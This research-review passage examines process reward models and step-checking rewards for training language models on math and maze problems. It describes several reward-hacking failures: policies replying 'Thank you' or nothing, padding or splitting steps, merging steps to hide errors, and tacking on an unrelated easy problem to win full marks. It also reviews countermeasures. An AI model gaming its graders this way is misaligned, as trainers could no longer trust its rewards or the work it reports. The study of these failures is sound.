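The two policies failed differently partly because their solutions were scored by different rules. A policy scored only on its last step can gain by writing a convincing ending. If a solution's score is instead that of its lowest-scoring step, every extra step can lower it, so the safest solution is a short one that claims nothing.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) credited each reasoning step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The run collapsed after only 25 training steps. General remarks about how to approach a problem scored well and actual solution steps often didn't, so this rule pushed the model towards planning a solution without carrying it out.

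They then switched to the lowest score, and training stayed stable for much longer. Around training step 270, however, the policy began to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to give an empty response. Their PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless first line gets a good score even if the response ends there.

Counting the share of correct steps encourages a policy to split them. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a reward that combined this share with the grader's verdict on the whole solution:

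reward = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 if the grader accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't. As training went on, the policy wrote more steps. One problem asks which bases b greater than 9 make 17 a divisor of 97, with both numbers written in base b. The policy solved it in 19 steps early in training. Later it used 39, with one line for the fact that 17 is in base b and another for the fact that 97 is.

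The longer solution reaches the right answer but contains a false step: it lists 14 as a divisor of 56 greater than 16. One wrong step in 39 lowers the share of correct steps by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for one in 19. After weighting, the difference in reward is about 0.01. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if all the solutions to a problem get the same verdict, differences this small determine which ones it reinforces.

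Another rule in the same study gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps. A correct step therefore earns 0.2 in a five-step solution but 1.0 in a one-step solution. The policy responded by merging its whole solution into one step. This also hid mistakes, because the grader typically judged the merged step by its first part.

How a policy fails can depend on the PRM as well as the scoring rule. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a 7-billion-parameter policy ended up writing empty or meaningless replies with one PRM and single-step replies with another. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how the steps in each PRM's training data were labelled.

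### Hard problems and a small policy

The low accuracy in *Reward Under Attack* is weaker evidence against PRMs than it looks, because a policy this small may be unable to do much better on AIME problems with any reward. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar model, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with rewards for correct answers to easier problems. Its accuracy rose from 29.6 to 59.0 percent on MATH500 (500 competition problems), but reached only 4.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. *Reward Under Attack* reports no run with an outcome reward, so its accuracy figures can't show how much worse the PRM was than an outcome reward.

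Very hard problems are also where a PRM's mistakes matter most. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, give a formula for a grader that accepts every correct solution and also a fraction α of the wrong ones. If a fraction p of all solutions is correct, then

share of accepted solutions that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p)α)

Suppose the grader accepts every correct solution and one in five wrong ones. If half of the policy's solutions are correct, 83 percent of the accepted ones are correct, but if only one in a hundred is correct, that share falls below 5 percent.

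An outcome reward teaches the model nothing when all its solutions are wrong. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the same policy model as in the AIME runs, to find paths through a graph too complex for it. It never found a correct path, so it never got a reward and didn't learn. By contrast, a PRM gives different scores to eight solutions even when all of them are wrong, and GRPO then reinforces whichever one scores highest.

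On more suitable problems, PRM scores can help even a small policy. Cheng and colleagues used about 8,000 problems from the harder levels of MATH. They trained their PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used the lowest step score as its reward. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent.

| Policy | Before training | Outcome reward | PRM only | PRM, plus known answers for 10% of problems |
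|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Training on PRM scores alone worked about as well as training on an outcome reward, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30 percent as many steps. But these figures come from the best version of each policy saved during training. In every PRM-only run, the policy eventually exploited the grader, and it would be hard to tell when to stop training without known answers to test the policy on.

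The AIME runs show how badly training on PRM scores can go, but not how it usually goes. The problems were extremely hard, the policy was small, the reward came only from a PRM's scores, and both PRMs date from 2024 or early 2025. The collapse to one sentence is still a real failure, because a response that doesn't attempt the problem should not get full marks, even when the policy can't solve it.

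### Making the reward harder to exploit

The simplest remedy is to reward some correct answers as well. For the last column of the table, Cheng and colleagues added known answers for only a tenth of the problems, and the policies stopped drifting into empty replies. The improvement in accuracy is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the 4-point gain over PRM-only training comes from a benchmark of 40 questions, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. Without that benchmark, the gain is 0.6 points.

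Checking solutions against known answers doesn't prevent every failure either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions with correct answers. These passed the answer check, and the PRM did not penalize the repetition.

*Reward Under Attack* suggests combining PRMs that have different weaknesses. Shihab and colleagues also found that Qwen and Skywork are weak in different places. They propose pairing a PRM with a language model that criticises the solution, and using the lower of the two scores. This might well have stopped the collapse to an opening sentence, because any competent critic would notice that the problem was still unsolved. It would not help against mistakes that both graders make.

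Training can also make PRMs stricter. Agrawal and colleagues point out that 73 percent of the step labels in PRM800K are "correct", which may teach a PRM to approve too many steps. They retrained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, to score the right one higher. To get more pairs, they took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong next steps because they came too early. This needs no new human labels, but it could teach a PRM to reject valid shortcuts.

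The table compares the resulting PRM, called PRISM, with the original PRM and with two generative PRMs, which write out their reasoning about a step before judging it. The figures are from PRMBench, the benchmark with planted errors.

| Grader | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 69.3 | 26.0 |
| PRISM | 87.3 | 47.1 | 40.2 |
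| GenPRM-7B (generative) | 52.3 | 26.1 | 26.2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B (generative) | 83.3 | 49.1 | 34.2 |

PRISM is clearly better at telling right steps from wrong ones. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, replacing the original PRM with PRISM raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2 to 42.5 percent. The gain on MATH500 was only 1.6 points, two other benchmarks got slightly worse, and accuracy on AIME was zero with both. Agrawal and colleagues don't report the policy's accuracy before training. Zeng and colleagues measured 55.7 percent on GSM8K for an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, so both PRMs may have made the policy worse, although differences in prompts and marking make the comparison unreliable.

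A grader that writes out its reasoning isn't always better. GenPRM-7B accepts far fewer wrong steps than the original Qwen PRM, but it also rejects almost half of the correct ones, so overall it separates right steps from wrong ones about equally well. ThinkPRM does better. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces it as a set of reasoning models trained on 1,000 written checks of solutions, which contained about 8,000 step labels. The 14-billion-parameter version found errors more accurately than a score-only PRM that started from the same model and trained on about 700,000 labels. The researchers tested ThinkPRM for choosing solutions and guiding searches, where the policy can't learn to exploit it.

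Rahman and colleagues used a generative process reward model to provide the training reward. Their 14-billion-parameter grader generated a judgement of each step with an explanation, then a verdict on the whole solution, which served as the reward. Training with this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average score on six benchmarks from 34.5 to 47.4 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for training with an outcome reward. Several of the benchmarks are small, but the lead was about as large when the researchers averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. Training with a similar grader that judged steps without written explanations raised the score to only 44.1 percent, which suggests that the explanations helped.

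This is the best evidence that a careful grader can replace known answers in training, but the training needed strict format rules. In runs without them, the policy failed to solve the given problem, then added an unrelated one that it could solve, such as multiplying a small matrix by −1/2. The grader gave full marks for the added problem, and accuracy on the benchmarks fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward unless the solution had exactly one answer and nothing after it. Such a rule blocks a trick that somebody has already noticed, whereas the policy can't exploit a grader's opinion if software checks the steps exactly, where a problem allows it.

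## Rewarding steps checked against a known solution

When a problem comes with a worked solution, software can check each step of an attempt by rule, so there is no learned grader whose mistakes a policy could exploit. In two recent experiments that used this kind of check as a reward, policies rewarded for steps scored higher on the main measure than policies rewarded only for answers. But one study measured success with the same step check that it used as a reward, and in the other, the most accurate policy wrote the least valid reasoning.

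### Turning a written solution back into a graph

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained their models from scratch, so they knew exactly what kinds of problems the models had seen. Each model had 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It first learned from 10 billion tokens of text to imitate solutions to artificial word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals. A program made each problem from a graph in which the nodes are quantities and an arrow from one quantity to another means the second depends on the first. Problems with more operations are harder.

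A very small problem of this kind might read: "A zoo has 3 lions and 2 more elephants than lions. How many lions and elephants does it have in total?" The number of elephants depends on the number of lions, and the total depends on both.

The models write each step in a fixed form ("Define ... as ..."), so software can rebuild a graph from the written solution and compare it with the reference graph. A quantity counts as correct only if the solution includes it, computes it from the same quantities as the reference, and gets the same value. The step score is the share of the reference's quantities that are correct, so extra quantities don't affect it.

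The mixed reward combines this score with a check of the answer:

reward = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × step score

Zhang, Neubig and Yue tried α = 0.2 and α = 0.5. They also tried a strict reward, which is 1 if the answer is right and every quantity is correct, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the rewards for five possible solutions to the zoo problem under these rules.

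| Solution | Step score | Answer only | Mixed (α = 0.2) | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lions = 3; elephants = lions + 2 = 5; total = lions + elephants = 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lions = 3; elephants = 5; total = lions + elephants = 8 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| lions = 3; total = 2 × lions + 2 = 8 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| lions = 3; total = 8 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| lions = 3; elephants = lions + 2 = 6; total = lions + elephants = 9 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |

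The solution that goes straight to 2 × lions + 2 is sound, since the zoo has 3 lions and 3 + 2 elephants. The one that only states a total of 8 could be a guess. Both get the same reward under every rule, because the check only counts quantities and links that appear in the reference. In the last row, the wrong number of elephants also makes the total wrong, so the solution loses credit for two quantities after one mistake.

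The check blocks the tricks that worked on learned graders. A confident style doesn't raise the score, and a reply that stops after its opening sentence scores 0 because it defines none of the quantities.

### Gains on practised and deeper problems

The models were first trained on problems of 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then used GRPO on problems of 11 to 14 operations, with a different reward in each run, and tested the models on problems of up to 20 operations. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128).

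| Reward | 2–14 operations, one attempt | 15–20 operations, one attempt | 2–14 operations, 128 attempts | 15–20 operations, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70.7 | 5.6 | 94.7 | 23.2 |
| Mixed, 20% answer and 80% steps | 75.4 | 9.9 | 94.7 | 27.7 |
| Mixed, half and half | 75.3 | 9.0 | 94.6 | 26.2 |
| Strict | 75.9 | 9.7 | 95.0 | 25.8 |

All three rewards that checked steps did better than the answer-only reward when the models had one attempt at each problem. On the deeper problems the gain was only about four points, but that is a large improvement over the 5.6 percent reached with the answer-only reward. The three differ from one another by less than two points in every column, which is too little to rank them. The strict reward did well even though it gives no partial credit. The models could already solve some of the training problems, so a group of attempts would often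 include at least one that passed.

A solution counts as solved in this table only if its answer is right and its whole graph matches the reference. The policies rewarded for matching steps were therefore tested on what they had trained to do, while the answer-only policy was partly tested on something it had never been rewarded for. The score is a product:

score = share of attempts with the right answer × share of those whose steps all match

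Suppose two policies both get the right answer to 12 percent of the deeper problems. If 47 percent of the first policy's right answers come with fully matching steps, it scores about 5.6. If 82 percent of the second policy's right answers do, it scores about 9.8. These scores are close to those in the table, although neither policy is better at finding answers.

Accuracy on answers alone would settle the question, but the appendix doesn't report it for the four rewards and confirms that every score in the paper uses the strict criterion. The most common type of error was a dependency mismatch, where a solution calculates a quantity from different quantities than the reference does. Rewarding steps made structural errors of this kind rarer, but that doesn't settle the question either, because a mismatch can be a real mistake or a valid shortcut like 2 × lions + 2.

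Some of the gain is probably real. The models had learned to write by imitating reference solutions, so they already tended to show every step when reinforcement learning began. An answer-only reward doesn't particularly encourage them to stop, but it doesn't discourage skipped steps either. On practised problems, the answer-only policy produced at least one fully matching solution in 128 attempts almost as often as the other policies, so it could clearly write in the required form. It did so less consistently, but we can't tell whether the inconsistency was in its mathematics or in how much of its working it wrote down.

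The result is stronger evidence about trace validity than about understanding. Rewarding the steps produces more solutions that are correct and also follow the reference step by step, including on problems deeper than any the model has practised. As evidence of understanding, it has the same weakness as the pupils' judging scores when those scores still included the method the pupils had just learned.

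The deeper problems are also a fairly easy test of transfer. A problem with 18 operations has a new structure, but it uses familiar kinds of operations and sentence templates. Solving it shows that a model can carry out a known procedure over more steps.

### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

The same paper investigates when reinforcement learning adds anything to what a model could already do. Each run started from the same pretrained model and used GRPO on about 200,000 problems of 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. The researchers did not compare rewards in these runs.

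On problems of 2 to 10 operations, which the model had seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved accuracy in a single attempt but not pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. The model therefore became more reliable on problems it could already solve. Practice on problems of 11–14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, improved pass@128 on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 operations. When the model practiced on problems of 17–20 operations, the reward stayed at zero. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that practice helps most on problems a model usually fails but sometimes solves.

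GRPO's arithmetic explains much of this. If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes n attempts, an all-or-nothing reward is informative only when some attempts succeed and others fail:

chance of a useful group = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

A group of attempts is useful only if it contains both a success to reinforce and a failure to compare it with, so very hard and very easy problems rarely produce useful groups. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, 88 percent of groups of six are useful at p = 0.3, compared with 0.6 percent at p = 0.001 and about 6 percent at p = 0.99.

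A step score can differ between attempts even when every answer is wrong, so a mixed reward might make harder problems useful for training. But the paper reports step-level rewards only for practice on problems with 11–14 operations, where an answer-only reward already worked.

The rise in pass@128 may mean that reinforcement learning created a new ability, or that it made a very rare success less rare. The paper treats the rise as a true gain in capability, because the model now solves problems that it had failed 128 times. But a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 12 percent chance of solving it within 128. If training raises its success rate to one in a hundred, that chance rises to 72 percent.

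The model's gains also depended on its pretraining. When 0.1 percent of the pretraining problems came from the upper end of the 2–10 range, practice on 11–14 operations added 5.9 points to pass@128 on the deepest problems. With 20 percent, it added 22.1 points.

In another comparison, the researchers split a fixed computing budget between GRPO and further imitation of worked solutions, using problems of 11–14 operations for both. Spending most of the budget on imitation and a little on GRPO gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems of that length. Spending more on GRPO worked better on problems with 15–20 operations, which were longer than those used in this training. Combining the two methods beat GRPO alone by up to 10.8 points on the deepest problems.

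### How much a model must know about a new setting

The other condition for a real gain concerns new settings, such as a change from zoos to schools. The arithmetic stays the same, so this is near transfer. In these runs, pretraining included zoo problems of every length up to 20 operations, but only the simplest school problems, which have two operations. GRPO then trained the model on both settings equally, at all lengths.

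When school problems made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve the longer ones, even though half of the GRPO problems were about schools. At 1 percent, they learned to solve them, including problems with 20 operations. The largest gain in pass@128 was about 60 points.

One percent is not a general threshold. It amounts to 100 million tokens here, and their content also matters. In one run in the appendix, school problems made up only 0.1 percent of pretraining but included long ones, and GRPO on zoo problems alone still improved performance on school problems. When school problems made up 1 percent of pretraining but included only the simplest, GRPO on zoo problems did very little for longer school problems. Making a tenth of the GRPO problems about schools raised pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points.

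These models could solve long zoo problems and had seen many short school problems, but they mostly failed at long school problems until they were trained on them. A person with the same knowledge would probably manage without special practice. The models' failure is some evidence that their skill was tied to its setting, at least at first. But a model with 100 million parameters, trained on only three kinds of word problem, is a poor guide to large models, whose training data covers most everyday settings. The runs also don't show whether rewarding steps would have transferred the skill any better than rewarding answers.

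Zhang, Neubig and Yue also compared the graphs of correct school solutions with those of zoo problems from training. The graphs were often very similar for short problems but more often different for long ones, and they call the different graphs novel reasoning structures. However, a solution counts as correct only if it matches the graph of its own problem, so a new graph mainly shows that the problem was new. It also shows that the model wasn't just copying a solution it remembered, but not that it came up with a new approach.

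### Better answers with worse reasoning

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used a larger model and more natural problems. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, where each problem comes with a worked solution. The step reward was the proportion of steps whose calculation matched one in the worked solution. To discourage padding, they reduced the reward for answers more than 1.5 times as long as the worked solution.

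The researchers compared this reward with an answer-only reward and with three mixtures. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions, and assessed the quality of four of the models' reasoning on 45 questions. They counted a trace as valid if it was logically well formed, with no contradictions or unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Share of valid traces | Share of steps matching the reference | Steps beyond the reference |
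|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.00 |
| Steps only | 63.73 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.49 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.49 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40 | – | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30 | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 53.75 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.64 |

The step reward led to about 130 more correct answers than the answer-only reward. A gap that large can't be luck in the choice of test questions, but it could partly be luck in training, because the researchers trained only one model with each reward. The mixture with 10 percent of its weight on steps did worse than the answer-only reward, although mixtures with more weight on steps did better. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflict at that setting, but the lower score could also mean that results vary by several points from run to run.

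The gain over the untrained model is harder to interpret. The untrained model scored 33.13 percent without writing out its reasoning, so the 30-point improvement includes any gain from writing out steps alone.

The abstract reports that the step-only policy wrote traces with "higher step validity" and stayed closer to the reference length than the answer-only policy. The table shows the opposite on both counts. The rest of the paper is consistent with the table and describes the step-only traces as verbose, with repeated steps and detours. GPT-4o, which labelled the errors on the 45 questions, often found contradictions and structural inconsistencies in them. The abstract's description fits the policy trained on the 90/10 mixture instead.

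On the 45 questions, the step-only policy produced 10 valid traces (a validity of 0.22), the answer-only policy 18 (0.40) and the 90/10 mixture 27 (0.60). If the step-only and answer-only policies were equally good, a gap of eight traces would occur by chance roughly 7 percent of the time. The gap of 17 between the step-only policy and the mixture is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but both comparisons rest on one training run per policy.

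The gap between 64 percent accuracy and 22 percent validity also doesn't show that most of the right answers had faulty reasoning. A third of the 45 questions need six or more steps, compared with 11 percent of the full test set, so the policy probably got a smaller share of them right.

Two other figures for the step-only policy are odd. It averaged more than six extra steps, although the length penalty should have kept its solutions short. Even the longest reference solution in the test set, with 11 steps, allows only five extra steps before the penalty applies. The policy also had the lowest share of matching steps, even though its reward was meant to raise something close to that share. One possible explanation is that the reward divided the number of matches by the number of steps in the reference, while the evaluation divided it by the number of steps the model wrote. A policy could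 then earn more by trying many calculations, some of which would match. The paper gives the denominator only as "total steps", so it's hard to be sure.

If that explanation is right, a rule can lead to padding much as a learned grader can. Even with an exact check on each number, a model could still exploit the way the checks are added up. Giving the answer a weight of just 10 percent seems to have prevented most of the damage, while lowering accuracy by less than three points.

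One worked example in the paper suggests a more conceptual benefit. The problem asks how much crepe paper James needs, and the answer is the perimeter of a 20-by-15-foot rectangle, 70 feet. The untrained and answer-only models multiplied the sides and answered 300 square feet, while the step-only and 90/10 models found the perimeter. Choosing between area and perimeter depends on knowing what each is for. A single example can't show that step rewards improve this choice, but a test with many such problems could help show whether they do.

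The study has no transfer test. Its test questions have new stories and numbers but come from the same dataset as the training problems, so the higher accuracy is evidence of near transfer at most.

### When a valid solution doesn't match

A reward for matching one worked solution treats other valid routes as mistakes. Suppose a shop sells 3 boxes of eggs in the morning and 2 in the afternoon, with 12 eggs in each box. The reference solution works out 3 × 12 = 36, then 2 × 12 = 24, and adds them to get 60. Here is how two other solutions would score under a rule like that of Palandye and colleagues:

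| Solution | Answer | Matching steps | Step reward | 90/10 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 = 5; 5 × 12 = 60 | Right | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 × 12 = 36; 2 × 12 = 24; 36 − 24 = 12 | Wrong | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The wrong solution gets the higher reward, even in the 90/10 mixture. If these were two attempts in the same group, GRPO would make subtracting the eggs more likely and adding the boxes first less likely. Adding the boxes first uses the distributive law, (3 + 2) × 12 = 3 × 12 + 2 × 12, so the reward would discourage a shortcut that someone who understood the problem might well take. Benny's aide made a similar mistake by marking 2/4 wrong because the answer key listed 1/2.

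How often this happens depends on the problems. Many GSM8K problems have only a few natural solutions, and a model trained on many worked solutions will often produce the same one as the reference. In harder mathematics, valid solutions can share almost no steps. The graph check used by Zhang, Neubig and Yue is even stricter than matching numbers, because it rejects a correct value computed from different quantities. This may have mattered little in their experiment, because the models had learned to write by imitating one style of solution.

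*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* addresses the same difficulty, that reasoning can take many routes to one fixed answer. Its method lets the model explore freely and trains it to imitate only those of its own attempts that reach a verified answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Math* (2025) instead judges the whole solution against a rubric. A miracle step is a sudden jump to the right answer without a valid derivation, and rubric rewards reduced such jumps by 71 percent. A rubric can accept several routes, but applying it requires a learned grader, which brings back the risk that the policy will exploit the grader's mistakes.

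### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

An answer check is reliable but gives a model no training signal when all its attempts fail. A PRM can always score attempts differently, but it makes mistakes that a policy can exploit. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses each where the other is weak. For every problem, the policy writes eight solutions and software checks the answers. If some are right and some wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO without the PRM. If all eight are wrong, training uses the PRM's step scores instead. If all eight are right, the problem has no effect on the reward-driven part of the update.

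All-wrong groups are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 45.6 percent of MATH problems. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, it still failed every attempt on 39.9 percent. On a harder dataset, the share fell only from 82.9 to 78.2 percent.

In an all-wrong group, VeriGate credits each step with its own PRM score plus the scores of all later steps in the same solution, on the idea that a step deserves more credit if good steps follow it. For step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the credits are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The algorithm then subtracts from each credit the average across all steps of all eight solutions and divides by the standard deviation.

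This is the summing rule that Cheng and colleagues blamed for the early collapse of their own run. Part of the problem is that summing can give more credit to a longer solution with worse steps. The first step gets a credit of 5.0 in a solution with ten mediocre steps of 0.5 each, but only 2.7 in one with three good steps of 0.9 each.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that their method's advantages don't change if all the credits for a problem rise by the same amount or grow by the same factor. This protection is limited, because raising every step's score equally doesn't raise every credit equally. If the policy finds a phrase that adds 0.1 to every step's score, the first step of a ten-step solution gains 1.0 in credit and the first step of a three-step solution gains 0.3, so the longer solution benefits.

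The experiments suggest that most of the protection comes from the gate, which uses the PRM only when every answer is wrong. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results for each benchmark.

| What the reward uses | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only (ordinary GRPO) | 24.8 |
| One PRM score per solution, on every problem | 10.0 |
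| Summed PRM step scores, on every problem | 21.7 |
| Answers, with one PRM score per solution when all are wrong | 26.7 |
| Answers, with summed PRM step scores when all are wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Using the PRM on every problem produced a worse policy than an answer-only reward, for both ways of combining the scores. With the gate, both did better than the answer-only reward. Agrawal, Liu and Huang also tried adding the answer reward to every step's score on all problems, much like the mixed reward in the graph experiment, and found no consistent benefit. A fixed mixture may work well with exact step checks but badly with a PRM because the PRM's mistakes affect every problem, including those where the answer check already gives a clear signal.

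The gains are modest. The paper reports average relative improvements of about 20 percent for the smaller policy and 12 percent for one with 7 billion parameters. In percentage points, the average improvements are about 3.0 and 1.6. For the larger policy, a rise from 6.67 to 10 percent on the 30 AIME questions amounts to one more correct answer but counts as a relative gain of nearly 50 percent. A variant of GRPO that also uses only answers averaged 26.6 percent with the smaller policy, just over a percentage point below VeriGate.

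The PRM's scores do seem useful on very hard problems. In a separate test, the researchers trained the smaller policy only on 2,969 MATH problems that it still failed on every attempt after a first pass of training. It then scored 20.0 percent on MATH500 and 49.4 percent on GSM8K with an answer-only reward, compared with 35.0 and 68.0 percent with VeriGate. Some of this difference may be because answer-only training made the policy worse, since it had almost no successes to learn from.

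To test whether the reasoning had also improved, Agrawal, Liu and Huang scored solutions with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, which was not used in training. On average, VeriGate's solutions scored 0.14, while those from a policy trained directly on the first PRM's scores got 0.03. The first PRM's scores had the opposite order, with 0.20 for VeriGate and 0.51 for the directly trained policy. This is good evidence that direct training had exploited the first PRM. It is weaker evidence of valid reasoning, because both policies got under 2 percent of the answers right and Math-Shepherd is unreliable at scoring steps, performing worse than chance on PRMBench.

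VeriGate would handle the egg problem correctly. Adding the boxes first gives the right answer and subtracting the eggs doesn't, so the answer check alone would determine which approach is reinforced. But VeriGate can also reinforce invalid working that reaches the right answer. If two of eight attempts simplify 16/64 by striking out the 6s and the other six get the answer wrong, the policy learns to strike out digits, and the PRM's scores have no effect. The strict reward from the graph experiment would give those two attempts nothing, but it would also give nothing to a valid solution that took a different route from the reference.

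## Models trained on correct and on scrambled search steps

When practice on correct steps improves a model's answers, the model may have learned to use the steps, or it may benefit from writing any text before it answers. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by training models on problems paired with reasoning traces from different problems. These models still learned to solve the problems, and on some tests they did much better than models trained on correct traces.

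### Checking a search trace

The problems were mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A model was given the positions of the start, the goal and the walls, and had to write a legal path from start to goal. The traces came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored. It scores each cell by the number of moves from the start plus the distance to the goal, ignoring walls, and explores the cell with the lowest score first.

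Here is a maze small enough to solve by hand:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 2** | free | wall | wall |
| **y = 1** | free | free | free |
| **y = 0** | start | wall | goal |

The trace has a "create" line when A* puts a cell on the open list and a "close" line when A* explores it.

| Operation | Moves from start | Distance to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create and close (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
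| Create and close (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Create (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Create and close (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Create and close (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Create and close (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A* never explores the dead end at (0, 2), because its total is higher than the others.

Software can replay a trace like this line by line. It rejects the trace if a line creates a wall cell such as (1, 0), creates a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects traces that stop before the goal or lead to a different path from the one in the answer. It doesn't check whether the model explores the most promising cell first, so a trace that closed (0, 2) before (1, 1) would pass. A valid trace is a legal search, but not necessarily the one A* would make. The check is still strict, because one bad line in thousands of tokens is enough to fail a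 trace.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen design, which they reduced to about 380 million parameters by cutting its vocabulary to 944 tokens. They started from random weights, so the models had no earlier training on mazes or language. Each training set had 500,000 mazes with correct paths. Some models were trained on only the mazes and paths, while others were also given the correct A* trace for each maze. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with the trace from a different maze.

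They used two kinds of training maze. Wilson's algorithm makes mazes without loops, in which only one route joins any two cells. The other method scatters walls at random over 30 to 50 percent of the grid, which leaves loops and open areas. The tests added two more kinds of loopless maze (Kruskal and depth-first) and open "caves" carved by a random walk, with 1,000 mazes of each kind. These are the percentages solved:

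| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

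The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace. When the models trained on correct traces solved a maze, their traces were valid 92 to 98 percent of the time after training on Wilson mazes and 81 to 93 percent after training on mazes with random walls.

Models trained on Wilson mazes did about equally well with correct and swapped traces, except when tested on caves. Those trained on random-wall mazes scored higher with swapped traces on every test, by 33 points on caves. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the random-wall training from different starting weights, the lead on caves was still 21.5 points (87.8 to 66.3 percent).

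The models trained on correct traces had not learned a general version of A*. When the researchers gave the Wilson model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, where A* would go almost straight to the goal, it solved five. A similar model, trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, solved 67.8 percent of new mazes in that range but only 16.2 percent of those needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. The share of solved mazes with a valid trace also fell, from 87.9 to 51.8 percent.

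### Why an irrelevant trace might help

A swapped trace is still a correct search of another maze. It can teach a model which cells are neighbours and how a path continues from one cell to the next, in the same notation as the answer. Writing the trace also gives the model more computation before it produces a path. Either effect could explain why swapped traces worked so much better than answers alone.

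Neither explains why swapped traces sometimes worked better than correct ones. A likely reason is that a model trained on correct traces learns to read its path off the trace, so an error in a long trace can ruin the answer. A model trained on swapped traces has to work out the path from the maze itself, so errors in the trace do no harm. The error counts fit this explanation. Across the five tests, the random-wall model trained on correct traces produced malformed traces 31 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the one trained on swapped traces. That 27-point gap is larger than the average accuracy gap of 17 points.

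Replacing some of the correct traces in a smaller training set with swapped ones lowered accuracy, but replacing nearly all of them raised it again. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can learn to use its trace or to ignore it, but a half-swapped training set doesn't consistently train it to do either.

All these models learned by imitating traces, and no model in the study received a reward for a valid step, so the results are evidence about learning from correct steps, not about step-level rewards. A reward would work differently because it applies to traces that the policy itself generates for the given problem.

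### Rewarding solutions after imitation

The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions. The table shows how each model performed on the kind of maze it had trained on, before and after GRPO.

| Model | Mazes solved (%) | Valid traces among solved mazes (%) |
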